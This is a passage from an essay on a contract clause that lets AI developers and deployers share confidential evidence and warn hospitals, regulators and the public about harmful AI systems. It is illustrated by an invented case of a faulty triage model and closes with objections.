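> 2. A party with credible evidence that an AI system covered by this agreement is causing, or may well cause, serious harm to others must tell the other party at once. The developer must do this even if its evidence comes from another customer.
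> 3. The party with the evidence may use confidential information to investigate the danger. It may disclose what is necessary to prevent the harm:
>    (a) to affected businesses and public authorities, 24 hours after telling the other party, or sooner if waiting would put people at substantial risk;
>    (b) to the public, 72 hours after telling the other party, if people still need a warning to protect themselves.
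> 4. The disclosing party must leave out personal data. It must also leave out the names of businesses and their instructions to the model, unless people need them to protect themselves.
> 5. If a party objects to being named in public, [the reviewer] decides within 24 hours. If the reviewer misses this deadline, the disclosure may go ahead.
> 6. A party that follows this clause honestly and with reasonable care is not liable for the disclosure, even if the warning proves wrong.
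> 7. The deployer must give the developer an up-to-date list of emergency contacts for businesses that use its product. The developer may use the list only for warnings under this clause.

The second paragraph contains a duty as well as a permission. If a developer puts the same clause in all its contracts, each customer gives up a little confidentiality and in return hears about dangers that other customers discover. Customers will accept this more readily than a clause that only reduces their confidentiality.

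The sixth paragraph covers the risk that an arbitrator would treat a deliberate warning as willful misconduct and lift the cap on damages. The seventh is there because a developer may not know which hospitals use its customer's product. A customer list is commercially sensitive, so a deployer worried about sharing it with the developer could leave it with the reviewer instead.

A contract can't waive privacy law or stop a hospital that never signed it from suing. The deployer therefore needs a similar clause in its contracts with its own customers.

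### A triage tool in forty hospitals

In this invented case, a company sells a triage tool that forty hospitals use to rate how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. The tool runs on an AI developer's model. After an update, the model rates some patients with chest pain as less urgent than they are.

Each hospital sees 50 patients with chest pain a day, so the tool rates 2,000 a day in total. The update makes it wrongly downgrade an extra 0.5 percent of them, which is 10 patients a day. If the delay seriously harms one in 20 of those patients, the fault seriously harms one patient every two days.

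One hospital would struggle to notice the extra wrong ratings, because they occur about once every four days among the ordinary mistakes of a busy department. The 40 hospitals together see 6,000 of these patients in three days, which would take a single hospital four months. Only the company and the developer can combine the records, which is a strong reason to let them use confidential data to look for danger.

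A nurse at one hospital complains about two patients, and the company forwards the complaint to the developer in confidence. The developer runs 6,000 recent cases, without patients' names, through the old and new versions of the model. Doctors who review the differences find that the new version wrongly downgraded 30 more cases than the old one. The update has been in use for six days by then, so about 60 patients have received a wrong rating, and three of them will probably suffer serious harm.

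The company asks for the 30 days' notice in its old contract so that it can find the cause and test a repair before hospitals find out. If hospitals keep using the tool as usual, 15 serious harms will occur in those 30 days. A three-day notice period would reduce that to 1.5, but even that is hard to justify when nurses could start assessing these patients themselves this afternoon. At five minutes a patient, that would take about four hours of nursing time a day at each hospital.

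Switching off the model immediately would also be risky, because the tool would stop working in 40 emergency departments without warning. The developer should tell people in this order.

| When | Who | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The triage company | The test results and which version is faulty | Other customers' information |
| Within two hours | All 40 hospitals | The tool underrates some chest pain; nurses should assess these patients themselves and recheck those seen since the update | Which hospital complained, the company's instructions to the model |
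| Within two hours | Other deployers that use this version for medical work | The version underrates chest pain | The triage company's name |
| Within two hours | The health regulator | The hazard, the estimated number of patients, how the developer tested the model | Patients' names, the company's prices |
| The same day | Patients with a wrong rating | Their own hospital asks them to come back | Anything about other patients |
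| Day three | The public | The version, the fault, the dates and what hospitals have done | The company's name, if every hospital has acted |

The company should use the two hours to correct any mistakes and, preferably, send the warning itself, since hospitals know whom to call there. During the delay, about one more patient gets a wrong rating. If the company refuses, the developer uses the emergency contact list. The clause allows this without the usual 24-hour wait because there is about a 40 percent chance that the fault will seriously harm at least one of the next day's patients. A clause that waived the wait only when harm was "likely" might not have applied, since many lawyers take that word to mean more than 50 percent.

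Once every hospital has confirmed that it is assessing patients by hand, the developer withdraws the faulty version. The company can then have its 30 days to find the cause, because the faulty version is no longer affecting patients.

The public notice needs more care. People with chest pain can't choose a hospital by its software, and a frightening headline might persuade some to stay at home. If one in 200 of these patients did, that would be 10 people a day, as many as the tool was misjudging. The notice should therefore begin by telling anyone with chest pain to go to the hospital as usual. Naming the company would add little if all 40 hospitals have acted.

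Suppose three hospitals haven't replied by the third day. Without further action, they would have a serious harm about once every 27 days. Before the developer considers naming the tool in public, it should phone their emergency departments and ask the regulator to do the same. The developer could also withdraw the faulty version once those departments know the tool is about to stop.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a wrong rating seriously harms one patient in 20. If the true figure is one in 100, waiting 30 days leads to three serious harms instead of 15. The developer should still warn the hospitals the same day, because preventing three serious harms is well worth the extra nursing time.

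### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the developer has only the nurse's complaint and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is at fault. The expected harm from a day's delay falls to a twentieth of a serious harm, which is low enough to accept while it runs the comparison before alarming 40 hospitals. The evidence doesn't yet justify a public notice, but the developer should tell the company immediately and finish the comparison within a day. If the result is unclear, it should ask the hospitals to double-check chest-pain ratings and tell them how uncertain it is about the fault. Thirty days of silence would still cause 1.5 expected serious harms, the same as waiting three days when the fault is certain.

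If the harm is financial, the developer can wait a little longer. Suppose the model helps with billing and overcharges 10 patients a day by $3,000 each, which comes to $900,000 from 300 patients in 30 days. The hospitals can refund money but can't undo a heart attack, so the developer can give the company the full 24 hours before contacting them. But $3,000 is more than many households can spare, and a refund next month won't help somebody who has missed the rent. If the company stops the bills and repays everyone, the public doesn't need a warning. If the company refuses, the developer should make sure the patients find out, and could cite *Lachman* as well as the clause. An overcharge of $20 would fall outside the clause, though consumer law might still require a refund.

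In the last variation, the company has already switched the tool off, and the developer can check that requests from it have stopped. There will be no new wrong ratings, so there is little reason to name the company. The 60 patients from the past six days still need a call, and their hospitals need to know the same day because an untreated heart problem can get worse within hours. Other deployers may also be using the faulty version, so warning them is as urgent as before. The regulator can have a written report later in the week.

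### Objections

The most serious objection is that customers will share less. A company that expects its report to reach 40 hospitals may investigate alone for a month before telling the developer anything. In the triage case, that delay would lead to 15 serious harms, as many as would result from the secrecy the clause is meant to prevent.

Whether the clause does more good than harm depends on how often each kind of delay happens. Cutting a 30-day silence to three days prevents 13.5 serious harms. But many companies would warn hospitals promptly without a clause. If only one in ten would stay silent for 30 days, the clause prevents an average of 1.35 serious harms per fault. It would then do more harm than good if it made more than about one company in eleven wait an extra month before reporting a fault. Nobody has measured how customers would react, and the health software rule is no guide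 because it protects customers who want to speak.

The clause should therefore make reporting as low-risk as possible for customers. It already keeps the reporting hospital's name and files out of the warning. The parties could add that a report isn't an admission of fault, and the developer could agree not to raise prices or suspend access because of one. Customers also have their own reason to report, since a company that hides a fault has to keep using the faulty system until the developer finds the problem some other way.

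Large customers, such as a hospital chain or a bank, may have enough bargaining power to strike out the clause and insist on full secrecy, while smaller customers accept the exception. The developer would then lose the right to share evidence from the hospitals that see the most patients. Congress avoided this problem in health software by applying the rule to every certified vendor, so no hospital had to bargain for it. A statute could do the same for AI. Until then, developers could refuse to negotiate this clause, as they already do with many of their standard terms.

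Another objection is that developers will use safety as a pretext for hurting rivals. The clause makes this harder for the developer with the competing tax assistant. It would have to call the accounting firm as soon as it had credible evidence, so it couldn't hold the evidence until launch day. It would have to wait 72 hours before going public, and the firm might fix the problem in that time. It would then have to persuade the reviewer that users needed the firm's name. If it held the evidence back or published more than people needed, it would lose the sixth paragraph's protection.

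A developer could still abuse the exception by searching a rival's logs more thoroughly than anyone else's and then issuing warnings that are each justified on their own. To check for this, the reviewer could ask how the developer found the fault and whether it runs the same tests on its own products. Even a selective warning may be worth having if it is true, because the rival's customers are in the same danger whatever the developer's motive.

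The last objection is that people will ignore the warnings. A simple expected-harm calculation leaves this out. It can justify a warning even when the chance of a fault is only one in ten, but if the developer always warned at that level, nine warnings out of ten would be false. A busy emergency department might stop reading them by the fifth and miss the real one.

A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC removed the model cards partly because clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. Some commenters on the rule replied that the cards were for the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's software. The triage warning should go to the person in charge of each emergency department and begin with the instruction to assess chest-pain patients by hand. The technical explanation can go to the hospital's software team in a separate message.

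Developers should also keep uncertain warnings rare and label them clearly, so that nobody mistakes "please double-check while we test this" for "stop using this now". On the day a test clears the model, the developer should tell everyone it warned. It could also publish a yearly count of its warnings and how many proved correct, without naming customers. If nearly all of them proved correct, it was probably waiting too long to warn people, and if hardly any did, hospitals would have good reason to ignore its warnings.
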